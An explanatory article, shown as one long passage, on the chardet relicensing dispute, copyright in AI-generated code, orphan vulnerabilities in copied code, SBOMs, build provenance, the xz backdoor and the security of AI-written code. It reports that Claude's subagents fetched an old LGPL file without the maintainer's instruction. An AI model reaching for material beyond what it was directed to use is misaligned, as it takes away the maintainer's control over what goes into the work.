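Richard Fontana, a co-author of version 3 of the GPL and LGPL, saw no basis for requiring the new version to use the LGPL. As far as he knew, nobody had identified any protected expression from the older versions in the new one. Heather Meeker, a lawyer who specialises in open source, writes in *The Chardet Controversy* that his copyright analysis is probably right.

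### What Claude read during the rewrite

In his first reply, Blanchard said that the work began with "no access to the old source tree". Willison checked the rewrite plan in the project's repository and found that Claude had in fact looked at one old file, a list of encodings and their properties. Blanchard later published the full transcripts and a log of every old file that Claude had read:

| Old file | Why Claude read it | What it took from the file |
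|---|---|---|
| `charsets.py` | Blanchard wanted the new version to group encodings by era in the same way | The era of each encoding |
| `create_language_model.py` and `languages.py` | Blanchard recommended them for preparing training data | Character substitutions, and which encodings suit which languages |
| `__init__.py` | Blanchard asked for a comparison with older versions | The names and types of function inputs |
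| `universaldetector.py` | Claude's subagents, helper processes it had started, fetched the file without his instruction | A threshold of 0.20, a table of encoding names and some default settings |

Reading these files was probably not a breach in itself, because the LGPL lets anyone copy and study the code. But the log is evidence of where the new code may have come from.

The last file is the most awkward for Blanchard. It had 567 lines and, as he acknowledges, contained design patterns that came from Mozilla, whose detector Pilgrim had translated into Python. He points out that Git credits him with 510 of those lines, but Git credits a line to whoever last changed it, so the count can't show who devised the structure. His better argument is that Claude had finished the detection engine two days before its subagents fetched the file, and when they did, it was only making old settings work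 with the new code.

### Why a model complicates a clean-room rewrite

A clean-room rewrite produces evidence that nobody copied the original code. In the best-known example, Compaq wanted to sell computers that ran the same software as IBM's, so it needed a compatible BIOS, the program that starts the machine and controls its basic hardware. One team of engineers studied IBM's BIOS and wrote a specification of what it did. A second team, which had never seen IBM's code, wrote a new BIOS from the specification. If some lines in the two programs matched, it was therefore probably because the task required them.

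The law does not require a clean room. A programmer who has read the original may still write a different program, but will find it harder to prove that any similarities did not come from copying. Blanchard quotes the programmer known as antirez, who calls the clean room "just an optimization in case of litigation".

With chardet, Claude took the place of the second team, but it had almost certainly been trained on the original code. Blanchard asked it to describe the old version without looking anything up. It explained in some detail how the main parts worked, but it got the class hierarchy wrong, left out several components and invented names for things that had none. *2026-03-12 Opus 4.6* (yannleretaille, 2026) reports a similar test through Anthropic's programming interface, without tools or web access. The model described the library's design and wrote long excerpts that it presented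 as shortened versions of the real code. Neither test measured how much of the code Claude could reproduce exactly, but both show that it had far more information about the library than a specification would have provided.

Telling the model to avoid LGPL code is a weak safeguard, because its weights contain no record of which code was under which licence. Blanchard accepts that the instruction reduces the risk of copying without removing it. Meeker suggests that a model can serve as a neutral party between the new program and the people who know the old code. It would be neutral if its developers had left the old code out of the training data, which is hard to do for a library as widely copied as chardet.

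Pilgrim is therefore right that this was not a clean-room rewrite. But a clean room is only one way to prove independence, so the remaining question is whether version 7 contains protected expression from the older versions.

### The abstraction-filtration-comparison test

US courts often answer such questions with a test from *Computer Associates v. Altai* (1992), a case that also involved a rewrite. A programmer who moved from Computer Associates to Altai brought along source code and used it for about 30% of an Altai program. When Computer Associates sued, Altai's managers learned of this, locked the code away and had eight other programmers rewrite the affected parts. Altai had to pay $364,444 for the first version, but the Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit held that the rewritten version did not infringe.

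The test has three steps:

1. **Abstraction.** The court describes the original program at several levels, from its individual instructions up to its overall purpose.
2. **Filtration.** At each level, the court sets aside what copyright does not protect. This includes ideas, choices that efficiency or compatibility dictates, and material in the public domain.
3. **Comparison.** The court looks for anything the defendant copied from what is left, and considers how important it is to the original program.

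The second step would remove most of Ana's function. Converting durations is an idea, the number of seconds in an hour is a fact, and multiplying and adding is the efficient way to do the calculation. The order in which she handles the different cases and the wording of her error messages might remain. A library with thousands of lines involves many more choices, including how its parts fit together, so a court can find infringement even if no line is the same.

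Applied to chardet, the test gives roughly this result:

| Level | Versions before 7 | Version 7 | Would it survive filtration? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Guess a text's encoding | The same | No, it is an idea |
| General method | Rule out impossible encodings and score the rest by how often characters occur | Much the same | Probably not |
| Structure | Dozens of detectors run in parallel, each keeping its own score | Twelve stages run in sequence, and each can narrow the list of candidates | Possibly, but the structures differ |
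| Scoring of single-byte encodings | Sort pairs of characters into four classes of likelihood | Compare pairs of bytes with large tables of weighted frequencies | Possibly, but the methods differ |
| Public functions | `detect()` and others | The same names | Probably not, because compatibility requires them |
| Data | Tables of equivalent encodings and substitute characters | Some of the same entries | Mostly not, because they are facts |

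Blanchard argues that the general method is common property, citing encoding detectors from Google, IBM and Firefox that work in similar ways. IBM's detector is weaker evidence than the others because it drew on the same Mozilla research paper as chardet. The Firefox detector is a good example because its author worked at Mozilla but reused none of Mozilla's old code.

His similarity scores need more caution. JPlag ignores variable names and layout, so it can detect copied code that has been renamed or reformatted. The only matches it found between versions 6 and 7 were import statements, standard set-up code for a command-line tool and a list of short values. But the average similarity between versions 5.2 and 6.0 was also only 3.3%, even though Blanchard agrees that version 6 was a derivative work. The old detection code was still there, but he had added so much new material that the average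 fell. The maximum similarity, 80% for that pair and 1.3% for versions 6 and 7, is much better evidence.

Even a low maximum doesn't settle whether the new version is derived from the old one. Corbet (2026) points out in *The relicensing of chardet* that a translation of chardet into the language Lisp would share little text with the original, yet most people would call it derived. Blanchard's best evidence is therefore that the two versions have different structures. He has a stake in the result of that comparison, but anyone can check it against the public code.

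A second detector, Copydetect, found two substantive overlaps, in the code that counts null bytes and in a table of equivalent encodings. There are few ways to write the counting code, and the table mostly records facts. On the published evidence, Pilgrim would probably lose an infringement claim in the United States.

### How far Google v. Oracle helps

If version 7 still contains something protected, Blanchard could argue fair use, citing *Google v. Oracle* as he already does. The Java platform is a large collection of ready-made functions. Each function has a declaration, which gives its name and inputs, and implementing code, which performs the task. Google reused declarations that made up 0.4% of the platform's 2.86 million lines and wrote its own implementing code for Android phones.

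Six of the eight justices who took part sided with Google. They assumed, without deciding, that copyright protected the declarations, and found that all four fair-use factors favoured Google. Declarations are further from the core of copyright than most code. Google had used them to build something new and had taken only what programmers needed, and any harm to the market for Java on computers did not outweigh the public benefit.

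Google v. Oracle is good support for keeping chardet's public function names so that users don't have to rewrite their own programs. It would help much less if Claude had copied the detection code, because Google wrote its own equivalent. Google also used the declarations on a new kind of device, whereas chardet version 7 does the same job for the same users as version 6, which it is meant to replace.

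### Complaints about credit and the name

Some of the anger over chardet has little to do with copyright. According to a notice in the introduction to charset-normalizer, a rival library, version 7 of chardet used its ideas without acknowledgement, including a way of discarding encodings that cannot decode the text. Charset-normalizer was already under the MIT licence, and copyright doesn't protect ideas, so the complaint is closer to a charge of plagiarism.

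Other critics objected to the rewrite keeping the name chardet. ShiftMag's *License Laundering and the Death of Clean Room* argues that independent code should have its own identity, and that Blanchard was using trust the old project had earned. Blanchard replies that chardet has 130 million downloads a month, and that most users would have stayed on the slower version if he had released the new one under a different name. The name doesn't affect whether the code is derivative, but keeping it meant that users who upgraded automatically received code with a disputed licence, perhaps without noticing.

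### Where the dispute stands

On 24 March 2026 Blanchard changed the licence again, from MIT to 0BSD, and applied the change to all earlier 7.x releases. He was responding to Fontana, who doubted that anyone should put the MIT licence on code that a machine had apparently written almost entirely. The change does not resolve Pilgrim's objection, because if version 7 is a derivative of LGPL code, Blanchard had no right to release it under either licence.

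Pilgrim does not appear to have sued. Bradley Kuhn of the Software Freedom Conservancy, posting as bkuhn, said he was leading an analysis that would take a long time. He advised commercial users to call their lawyers.

Several groups that assemble Linux systems have stayed on version 6:

- openSUSE's change log, in an entry that Leuenberger, in *Accepting request 1337270 from devel:languages:python*, accepted in March, calls 6.0.0 "the last version before the infringement".
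- Fedora's packager, Beasley (2026), saw no rush to decide, and Fedora's *python3-chardet* page still listed 6.0.0 for the newest releases in September.
- Anavi (2026), in *python3-chardet*, proposed an upgrade for the Yocto Project in July. Reviewers pointed to the controversy, and the project rejected it.

The dispute also affected people who had never chosen to use chardet. *Cookiecutter, Chardet, and the Cascade* (Feldroy, 2026) describes tracing a warning in a popular tool for starting new projects to a package that depended on chardet. The fix looked like a change of version number but raised a licensing question.

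### Do AI rewrites destroy copyleft?

Many critics of the chardet rewrite fear that anyone can now have a model describe a GPL program and write a new one from the description, then publish the result under any licence. Corbet writes that if this is enough to remove copyleft conditions, the future of copyleft "looks even dimmer than it did before". Blanchard calls the concern legitimate but says the legal mechanism is old. The GNU project, which produced the GPL, began by reimplementing Unix, and Wine reimplements parts of Windows.

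He is right about the mechanism, because copyright doesn't protect what a program does, as the EU's Court of Justice confirmed in *SAS Institute v. World Programming* (2012). In practice, a GPL library was protected by the work needed to replace it. Blanchard estimates that his rewrite would have taken months by hand, at best. If a rewrite now takes days, a company that dislikes the GPL can easily replace the library instead of complying with its licence.

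But a model can also produce a rewrite that is a copy. Rephrasing a program file by file is much like translating it, and the result may well be a derivative work. Writing a new program from a description is safer, but Ding and colleagues found that some agents given only a specification still wrote programs made mostly of code from the original. Whether an AI rewrite is lawful therefore has to be judged case by case, by checking what the model read and what it wrote.

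Meeker argues that a rewrite made solely to avoid copyleft usually creates more work than it saves, because somebody has to maintain it and users have to trust it. The Chardet rewrite had unusual advantages, including a maintainer with more than a decade of experience and a large set of tests, but several Linux distributors still refused it.

In November 2026 Asahi Linux, a project that makes Linux run on recent Apple computers, announced a move from the MIT licence to the GPL, a copyleft licence. The project explained, in a statement quoted in Slashdot's *Asahi Linux Drops MIT and Goes Full GPL* (2026), that others had published its unfinished code without attribution or had "lazily rewritten" it with a language model to hide its origin. It said that the MIT licence allows this, which is not quite right, because anyone who copies a substantial part must keep the notice. The GPL adds a duty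 to publish the source code, which should make disguised copies easier to find, but it would not stop an independent rewrite.

Copyleft can therefore still be enforced against copying, but it loses some of its practical power over people who only want what the program does. Closed software is vulnerable too, particularly if its behaviour is easy to observe and test. Willison expects well-funded lawsuits once companies see their own products threatened.

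### Who owns machine-generated code?

A company that replaces a GPL library with generated code may not own the replacement, because US copyright requires a human author. The Copyright Office wrote in 1965 that the crucial question was whether the computer was "merely being an assisting instrument" or had itself conceived and executed the expression. It reaffirmed this view in a January 2025 report on generative AI.

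The report concludes that prompts alone do not give a user enough control over the output to make that user its author. A prompt conveys ideas, and the model chooses the expression. Trying again until the result is good doesn't change this. A person can still own:

- text of their own that remains recognisable in the output
- creative changes they make to the output
- a creative selection or arrangement of generated pieces.

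If Dev had asked for a parsing function and accepted it unchanged, neither he nor his employer would own anything the model had added. If he had written the function himself and had the model tidy it, his employer would keep the copyright in what he wrote. Cases in between are harder. If Dev spent a day correcting a generated file, many of his corrections would be the only sensible way to make the program work, and copyright might not protect them however much effort they took.

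The best-known court case is *Thaler v. Perlmutter*. Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, tried to register a picture and named his "Creativity Machine" as its sole author. The Copyright Office refused. A federal appeals court in Washington upheld the refusal in March 2025, ruling that the Copyright Act requires a human author. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in March 2026, so it did not rule on whether the appeals court was right. Thaler also argued that he was the author because he had built and used the machine, but the appeals court would not consider this because he had raised it too late. The case therefore does not settle how much a person must contribute to count as the author.

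Blanchard's rewrite would be a good test of that. He wrote the requirements, steered the design and reviewed the output, but says he did not write the code by hand. Under the Copyright Office's approach, his own documents are protected, but most of the Python code probably isn't.

Guadamuz (2026) argues in *AI has no copyright?* that the lack of copyright protection for AI output is less settled than people assume. The well-known refusals of protection are all American and mostly concern pictures. Google has reported that AI generates 75% of its new code, so on the common view much of a very profitable industry's recent work would be in the public domain. This gives courts and legislators a strong reason to revisit the question, but it isn't evidence of what the law is now.

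### Different rules in Europe

The European Union has no specific rule on generated works. Its Court of Justice protects a work only if it is the author's own intellectual creation, which seems to require a human author. *Copyrightability of LLM-generated code* (2026), a guide from the Free Software Foundation Europe, reports a 2024 survey of EU governments. Most thought existing law was adequate. They accepted that a work made wholly by a model cannot have copyright, but that a partly generated work may have it if the human contribution was significant.

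The United Kingdom and Ireland give a different answer, under laws written before language models existed. If a work has no human author, the UK's 1988 act treats the person who made "the arrangements necessary for the creation of the work" as its author. Protection lasts 50 years from the end of the year the work was made. Ireland's 2000 act has a similar rule, with a term of 70 years from first lawful publication.

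It is unclear whether Dev, his employer or the company that built the model makes the arrangements when Dev prompts it, though a user who decides what to make has a good claim. It is also unclear how a work with no human author can meet the modern test of originality, which requires an author's creative choices. Irish courts must also apply EU law. The UK government has considered abolishing its rule. For now, the same function might have an owner in the UK but not in the US.

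### Why unowned code can still infringe

Whether code has an owner and whether it infringes are separate questions. If Dev's function contains protected expression from Ana's, Ana still owns that expression, even if nobody owns the rest. Meeker therefore calls the debate over the copyright in chardet 7 a "red herring" for Pilgrim's complaint, which depends on what the new code took from the old.

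Lack of ownership is a problem mainly for people who want to impose conditions on the use of their code. Nobody needs permission to copy code that has no copyright, so nobody has to accept a licence's conditions to copy it. Suppose Chloe has a model write an entire library and publishes it under the GPL. If US law gives her no copyright, a company could sell a modified version without sharing its source. She might have a contract claim, but only against someone who had agreed to her terms.

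The problem hardly arises with 0BSD because the licence imposes no conditions, which is why Blanchard's second change of licence answered Fontana's doubt. A copyleft project cannot solve the problem this way, and it can protect less of its program as it accepts more generated code.

Most real programs mix human-written and generated code. The GPL still binds anyone who copies the human-written parts, so a company that wanted only the parts not covered by the licence would have to know which parts those were. The project would need the same information to enforce its licence.

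### Recording what people contributed

Companies that sell closed software have a similar problem, since a competitor who obtains their code might copy the parts that copyright doesn't protect. Law360's *'Vibe Coding' Pushes Cos. To Rethink Copyright Protection* reports that businesses are documenting what their engineers contribute, keeping people involved in high-value projects and relying more on trade secrets. Trade secret law doesn't require a human author, but it only protects information its owner keeps secret, so it doesn't cover published code.

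An ordinary commit history is a poor record of what people contributed. Git attributes all 3,931 lines of chardet 7 to Blanchard, who did not write them by hand. A company that relied on such a history in court could expect the other side to ask how the code was written.

To register copyright in its code honestly, a company also has to know which parts people wrote. The US Copyright Office expects applicants to disclose machine-generated material that is more than trivial and to exclude it from their claim. An applicant who knowingly gives false information may lose the registration.

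A useful record would contain the following:

| What to keep | What it helps to show |
|---|---|
| Dated designs and code that people wrote before using the model | What expression the model started from |
| The prompts, the model's name and version, and its unedited output | What the model added |
| The changes people then made to that output | What people added afterwards |
| A list of existing files the model read, with their licences | What it could have copied while it worked |
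| The names and employers of the people involved | Who owns the human contribution |

The third item is the easiest to lose. If Dev generates a function, edits it and saves everything in one commit, nobody can later separate his work from the model's. He could avoid this by committing the raw output before he edits it, which takes a few seconds. His edits would still have to be creative enough for copyright to protect them.

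chardet's *Changelog* shows a simpler approach. It marks many entries "via Claude" and explains that Blanchard directed the design, reviewed the output and takes responsibility for the result. These labels tell users which changes involved the model, but not which lines a person wrote. The entry for version 7.0.0 originally had no such label and gave the licence as MIT. It now reads "via Claude" and 0BSD, as a later copy of the changelog by chardet (2026) shows. The corrections make it more informative, but a court would normally give more weight to a record made at the time. Blanchard's transcripts are better evidence in that respect, because they preserve his instructions and the model's actions as they happened.

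Such a record can also hurt the person who keeps it. The transcripts support Blanchard's claim that Claude never opened the core detection files, but they show that it read all of `universaldetector.py`. A company's logs might show that its engineers contributed little beyond prompts, or that someone pasted in a competitor's code. In a US lawsuit the other side can usually demand to see the logs, and deleting them once a dispute is likely can lead to penalties.

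## How does losing track of code spread security flaws?

If Ana fixed a security flaw in her function, the fix would reach only her own repository. Ben could follow his link to her project and check for changes, but Chloe and Dev would have no reason to think the flaw affects them. A model that learned the flawed version may also keep reproducing it for other people. Researchers use the term "orphan vulnerability" for a flaw that remains in copies after the original is fixed.

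Imported packages are easier to keep up to date than pasted code. A flaw in a well-known package usually gets an entry in CVE, the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities, and the entry lists the affected versions. Tools such as GitHub's Dependabot check a project's dependency files against known flaws and propose updates. Pasted code has no package name or version for these tools to check.

### From zlib to an unpatched copy

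zlib is a compression library that thousands of programs use. In version 1.2.8, the file `inftrees.c` moved a pointer to before the start of an array, and the C language doesn't define what happens then. zlib's developers fixed this in 2016. According to CIRCL's *CVE-2016-9840* (2017), a record kept by a Luxembourg security centre, the CVE entry appeared in May 2017.

PointCloudLibrary (PCL), an open-source library for processing 3D scans, had its own copy of `inftrees.c`. *File-Level Copying Is an Implicit Dependency in Open Source* (He, Mockus and colleagues, 2026) reports that the copy went without the fix for nearly nine years. PCL's dependency list did not mention the copy, so no scanner could connect it to the CVE entry. In March 2025 someone noticed and sent PCL a pull request with the fix. The copy got its own entry, CVE-2025-4638, that May. INCIBE, Spain's cybersecurity institute,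 rates its severity at 9.8 out of 10 (*CVE-2025-4638*, 2025).

That score probably overstates the danger to most users. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-4638* explains that PCL has used the system's zlib by default since version 1.14.0, so the flaw matters only in older versions or when someone has chosen the bundled copy. Changing the default is also a better remedy than patching the bundled copy, because the system's zlib gets later fixes along with the rest of the system.

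### How often copies miss a fix

In *The Extent of Orphan Vulnerabilities from Code Reuse in Open Source Software*, Reid, Jahanshahi and Mockus (2022) looked for copies of four known flaws in World of Code, a collection of nearly all public repositories. For each flaw, they started with the commit that fixed it. They treated earlier versions of the file as vulnerable and later ones as fixed, then searched for other projects that had ever contained an exact copy of a vulnerable version. These are the results for three of the flaws:

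| File in the project's latest version | libpng, an image library (fixed in 2017) | Heartbleed in OpenSSL, an encryption library (fixed in 2014) | Another OpenSSL flaw (fixed in 2021) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A known vulnerable version | 63,441 projects | 121 | 1,614 |
| A known fixed version | 458 | 3,156 | 11 |
| Changed in some other way | 20,274 | 211 | 1,079 |

Heartbleed was widely reported, which may be why so few copies remained. Of the 121 projects that still had it, 113 had been inactive since before the fix. The libpng figure is less reliable because the researchers counted all 951 earlier versions of the file as potentially vulnerable, including any from before the flaw appeared. Many of the projects were forks, which are copies of a whole repository that people often make just to propose a change. For the 2021 flaw, grouping forks with their originals reduced 1,614 projects to 132,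 although four of those had more than 10,000 stars.

Reid and colleagues selected projects containing copies of libpng that were not forks and had a commit in the previous 18 months, which left 1,457 after they removed duplicates. They checked a random sample of 88 by hand and confirmed that 82 were still vulnerable. Dependabot had not flagged the libpng flaw in any of those hosted on GitHub, though it had found other problems in several.

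The researchers then sent a patch to the maintainers of all 82 projects. Within two weeks, seven accepted it, one updated libpng instead and two said they would keep the vulnerable code. The others did not reply. Two weeks is a short time for volunteers, but the result suggests that many copies would stay vulnerable even if someone told their owners about the flaw.

In a larger 2026 study, He and colleagues sampled 0.1% of the commits in World of Code and found 690,500 events in which a file appeared to have come from another project. Developers recorded where the file came from in only 4.3% of these events, and which version it was in 2.0%. About 29% of the events were generated files or coincidences, but leaving those out raises the share with a recorded source only to about 5.5%. The researchers may have missed some records, because they checked commit messages and discussions but only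 part of the copied text.

The researchers also traced files with known flaws and found 17,314 commits that copied a vulnerable version. In 88% of these, the project had vendored a library, meaning it had copied the library into its own folders. Between 47% and 84% of the vulnerable copies later received a fix. The lower figure includes only copies that became identical to the fixed original, while the upper one includes copies with any later edit, even an unrelated one. Where they could measure the delay between the original fix and the change to the copy, the median was 640 days.

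In forks and other projects that regularly take changes from the original, at least 71% of vulnerable copies received the exact fix, compared with 44% of vendored copies. Yet both groups recorded the source only about 10% of the time in the main sample. Regularly taking updates therefore seems to matter more than recording the source, although a maintainer has to know the source to take updates from it.

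He and colleagues suggest a tool that prompts developers to record the source address, the commit and any local changes when they copy a file. Telling programmers not to copy files would not be a good solution, because 70% of the vendored copies whose developers gave a reason existed because the original was broken, slow to change or unresponsive.

### Insecure snippets from Stack Overflow

Some copied code was insecure from the beginning. Fischer, Böttinger and colleagues (2017), in *Stack Overflow Considered Harmful?*, collected 4,019 security-related snippets from Android discussions on Stack Overflow. They labelled 1,360 by hand as secure or insecure and trained a classifier to label the rest. They then compared the snippets with the code of 1.3 million free Android apps, using a method based on both a program's text and how data and control move through it.

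Security-related snippets appeared in 15.4% of the apps, and 97.9% of those apps had at least one insecure snippet. Most of them had the same one, which appeared in 180,388 apps. It makes an app accept any certificate, the digital document a server uses to prove its identity, so an attacker on the same network can pose as the server. All the other insecure snippets appeared in 43,941 apps, or 3.4% of all the apps studied.

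Some of this code may not have come from Stack Overflow. Far more apps matched code in questions than in answers, and people who ask questions often post code they already have. The study is therefore better evidence that insecure code was widespread than that it came from Stack Overflow.

Users had already posted warnings under the most common insecure snippet. Snippets with warnings were copied into more apps than those without, perhaps because popular snippets attract both copiers and critics. A warning on the web page does not help someone who gets the code from another project.

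Jallow and Bugiel (2025), in *Stack Overflow Meets Replication*, tracked 2,370 of Fischer's snippets up to 2023 and found that only nine had changed from insecure to secure, so most had no fix that the apps could have missed. Jallow and Bugiel could not repeat the app scan because parts of the original software no longer worked, so the original scan's figures describe apps from 2015 and 2016.

When contributors fix a snippet, projects that copied it rarely update their copies. In *Measuring the Effects of Stack Overflow Code Snippet Evolution*, Jallow, Schilling and colleagues compared 1.5 million revised snippets with 11,479 popular GitHub projects. They found outdated copies in 2,109 projects, 43 of which lacked a security fix. One was Apache Lucene-Solr, a widely used search system. Its developers had added a snippet in January 2012, and a contributor corrected a flaw in the original in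 March 2021, after a comment pointed it out. On average, a project had contained the insecure code for almost three years before anyone on Stack Overflow raised the problem, so a check at the time of copying would have found no warning.

### Software bills of materials

A software bill of materials (SBOM) lists a program's components. It typically gives each component's name, version and supplier, and shows which components depend on which others. It can also include their licences. When researchers disclosed a serious flaw in the logging library Log4j in December 2021, many companies had to search their products for the library. An accurate SBOM for each product would have made the search much quicker.

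Most tools that generate SBOMs rely heavily on dependency files, so they find the packages a developer has declared but can easily miss pasted code. *Poking Around in the Dark* (Naiakshina, 2026) examined popular generators, including Syft, Trivy and Microsoft's tool, and found that none covered every way components get into software. *Hidden Dependencies and Component Variants in SBOM-Based Software Composition Analysis* (Rasheed, McPhee and colleagues, 2026) found that popular scanners that read SBOMs do not identify cloned components consistently, so they can give different results on whether the same product is vulnerable.

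PCL could have added "zlib 1.2.8" to its list by hand, so that a scanner could match it to the CVE entry. A short fragment is harder to list because twenty lines from the middle of a file have no version number. CVE entries usually identify products and versions rather than individual functions.

Another approach is to ignore names and compare the files themselves with known vulnerable ones, as He and colleagues recommend. But an exact comparison fails if someone has changed even one character. Reid and colleagues checked ten projects that had edited the libpng file and found two still vulnerable. Tools that look for similar code can catch some edited copies, though *VulCoCo* (2025) reports that existing tools often miss flawed code with a different structure.

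*A Reality Check on SBOM-based Vulnerability Management* (2025) says that the poor output of current tools makes it "practically impossible" to use SBOMs for finding flaws and managing licences. That seems too strong for declared packages, since even an incomplete list can show that a product contains Log4j, but it is fairer for copied code.

It is hard to tell how widely companies use SBOMs, because suppliers often send them privately to customers and no registry counts them. In a 2021 Linux Foundation survey, 78% of organisations expected to produce or use them the following year. Legal duties to list components should increase their use. GitHub can already generate an SBOM for a repository on request, so incomplete lists are now a bigger obstacle than the work of making them.

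### Signed build provenance

Users usually receive a package or a compiled program rather than a copy of the repository. Signed build provenance lets them check which source and process produced it. Suppose Chloe publishes her project as a package:

1. An automated build service fetches a particular commit from her repository and builds the package.
2. The service computes a digest, a short value that in practice changes if anyone alters the file.
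3. It signs a statement containing the digest, the repository, the commit and the build instructions it followed.
4. A user's installer computes the digest of the downloaded file, compares it with the statement and checks the signature.

The signed statement is called an attestation. *Kettle* (2026) explains that a standard called in-toto provides its general format, and SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) defines the fields that describe a build. SLSA also sets levels of protection for the build process. According to *Viewing package provenance*, users of the package registry npm can follow links to the source commit, the build file and a public log. The npm site shows an error if the commit or repository has disappeared.

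If an attacker replaces Chloe's package with a different file, the digest no longer matches. If the attacker steals her password and uploads a new release directly, the release may have no attestation. But an attestation traces a package only as far as the repository that built it. Chloe's would correctly name her repository, but it would not show that the function came from Ana or reveal an unpatched flaw.

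Missing attestations can also be hard to interpret. *A Difference Without a Distinction* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) tested a setting in pnpm, a program that installs npm packages. The setting rejects a release that has weaker evidence of its origin than an earlier release of the same package. It blocked the latest versions of 16 of the 1,000 most popular packages. In 14 cases the cause was a single release of the semver package, which was a security fix that a maintainer had published by hand.

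The setting can detect an attack only if an earlier release of the package had such evidence, as was true of 17.5% of the packages in Santos-Grueiro's census of attacks on npm. In a separate set of reconstructed attacks, the setting flagged 17 malicious releases, but the attackers could have used the access they already had to add evidence and get 15 of them through. The setting checks what kind of evidence a release has, but not whether that evidence names the right repository.

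Signed build provenance is now common among actively maintained packages on some registries. Santos-Grueiro found it on at least one release of 43% of sampled npm packages and 40% of those on PyPI, the main registry for Python. The samples favour packages with frequent releases, so the shares across all packages are probably much lower. Maven Central, the main registry for Java, had almost none.

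PyPI (2025) reported that more than 50,000 projects used trusted publishing, in which a registered build process uploads releases without a stored password. These projects accounted for more than 20% of the files uploaded that year. Trusted publishing makes attestations easier to produce, but a project can use it without producing any.

### What each could have done about the xz backdoor

XZ Utils is a set of compression tools found on most Linux systems. In 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan began sending the project useful patches. Other accounts, which may have belonged to the same people, pressed its overworked maintainer to accept help. By 2023 Jia Tan was a trusted maintainer who could publish releases.

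*Build Code is Still Code* (2026) describes the two parts of the backdoor. Jia Tan hid the malicious code in the public repository, disguised as test files, and altered a build script to activate it. The altered script was only in the release archive, the bundle of source files that many Linux distributions download and compile. When a distribution built version 5.6.0 or 5.6.1 from that archive, the script extracted the hidden code and linked it into the compression library.

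On some systems, the program that handles remote logins loads this library. The backdoor let anyone with the attacker's secret key run commands on such a machine without logging in. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found it in March 2024 while investigating why logins were taking half a second longer than usual. By then, it had reached mostly test versions of Linux distributions. It could have spread much further, since nearly 30,000 Debian and Ubuntu packages used XZ Utils, according to *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026).

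After Freund's discovery, an SBOM could have helped companies find the machines that had XZ Utils 5.6.1. It could not have warned anyone earlier, because it would have correctly listed a version that looked like an ordinary release at the time.

Anyone who compared the archive with the repository could see that they differed. But *On the critical path to implant backdoors* (2024) points out that developers of C programs often make release archives by hand and include slightly modified files, so a difference was not suspicious in itself. Of the about 61 Debian packages it examined, all of which important server programs depend on, only 10 used the archive generated automatically from the repository.

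Build provenance could have closed this gap if distributions had accepted only archives built by an automated service from a public commit. An archive that Jia Tan had assembled by hand would then have lacked a valid attestation. Provenance added later, when a distribution compiled the program, would not have helped, because it would have accurately recorded a build from the bad archive. Reproducible builds, which let others confirm that the same source produces the same program, have the same limitation.

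However, Jia Tan could have responded by putting the altered script in the repository. Other developers would have been more likely to notice it there, although none had noticed the malicious test files already in the repository. The attestation would still have been valid because Jia Tan was authorised to change the code and publish releases. It would have identified the account but not the person behind it, whom nobody has publicly identified. *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (2026) warns against treating such records as proof that a system is safe.

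*Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* proposes that several people review each component, which would make an attack by one maintainer harder. But a small project may not have enough reviewers, and an attacker can create multiple false identities. *Build Code is Still Code* proposes restricting what each stage of a build can read and change, so that code disguised as a test file can't get into the finished library. This would have blocked Jia Tan's method even if every reviewer had trusted the account.

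## Is machine-generated code less secure, and does knowing its origin help?

Unlike the xz backdoor, most security flaws are accidental, and language models introduce many of them. When researchers ask models for code in situations where security matters, roughly 40% of the answers contain a known kind of flaw. But people make the same mistakes, and studies of real projects have found mostly small differences between machine-generated and human-written code, with the machine-generated code more secure in some respects.

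### The first experiments

Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues tested GitHub's Copilot in *Asleep at the Keyboard?* (2021), using 89 scenarios they wrote around well-known kinds of flaw, such as putting a user's text straight into a database command. Copilot completed them with 1,689 programs, about 40% of which were vulnerable. The researchers chose situations where mistakes are easy to make, so the figure isn't a rate for ordinary code. It also doesn't show that Copilot did worse than a person would have, because no programmers were asked to do the same tasks.

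Two later teams compared people with and without an AI assistant. Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022), at Stanford, gave 47 participants short security tasks, such as encrypting a message. Those who could use OpenAI's Codex wrote less secure code and were more likely to believe it was secure. Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues (2023) had 58 students write a shopping-list program in C. Students with an assistant introduced severe security bugs at a rate no more than 10% higher than the others.

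*Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) calls these conclusions partly conflicting. The tasks may explain the difference. Encryption requires specialised knowledge, so a bad suggestion can mislead someone who lacks it, whereas a list exercise is ordinary programming. Both teams used early versions of Codex, which stronger models have long since replaced.

### Veracode's tests

Veracode, a company that sells security testing, regularly tests new models on a fixed set of programming tasks in Java, Python, C# and JavaScript. It checks each answer for one of four kinds of flaw. The prompts don't mention security, so the results show what users get when they don't ask for secure code.

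In July 2026, Veracode's *LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer* (2026) reported an average security pass rate of 56% across four rounds of tests and more than 100 models. That summer's round covered 11 new models and 80 tasks, according to Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026), and the best model, GPT-5.5, passed 68%. Underhill (2026), in *Veracode Finds AI-Generated Code Still Struggles With Security*, describes the models' syntax as near perfect.

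The October round was more encouraging. Veracode (2026) reported an average of 62%, with Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Sol sharing first place at 73%. But Vonk (2026), in *AI-written code is getting safer, mostly where it was easy*, points out that the improvement was almost entirely in one kind of flaw:

| Flaw | What an attacker can do | Passed in July | Passed in October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak cryptography | Break outdated encryption | 87% | 87.4% |
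| SQL injection | Insert commands into a database query | 83% | 83.7% |
| Cross-site scripting | Run a script in another user's browser | 15% | 18% |
| Log injection | Insert false entries in a program's log | 12% | 12.6% |

A programmer can usually prevent cross-site scripting by choosing a function that treats a user's text as text rather than as part of the web page. Models' training data contains many examples of this. Log injection is harder to prevent because the programmer has to trace the text all the way to the log, and it may pass through several functions first.

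Vonk also could not reconcile the 62% with the rest of the results. The plain average of the four October figures in the table is 50.4%, only about one percentage point above July's. Veracode may have given some tasks more weight, but it has not published any weights. It also tested 18 models in October instead of 11, so part of the increase may come from a stronger set of models.

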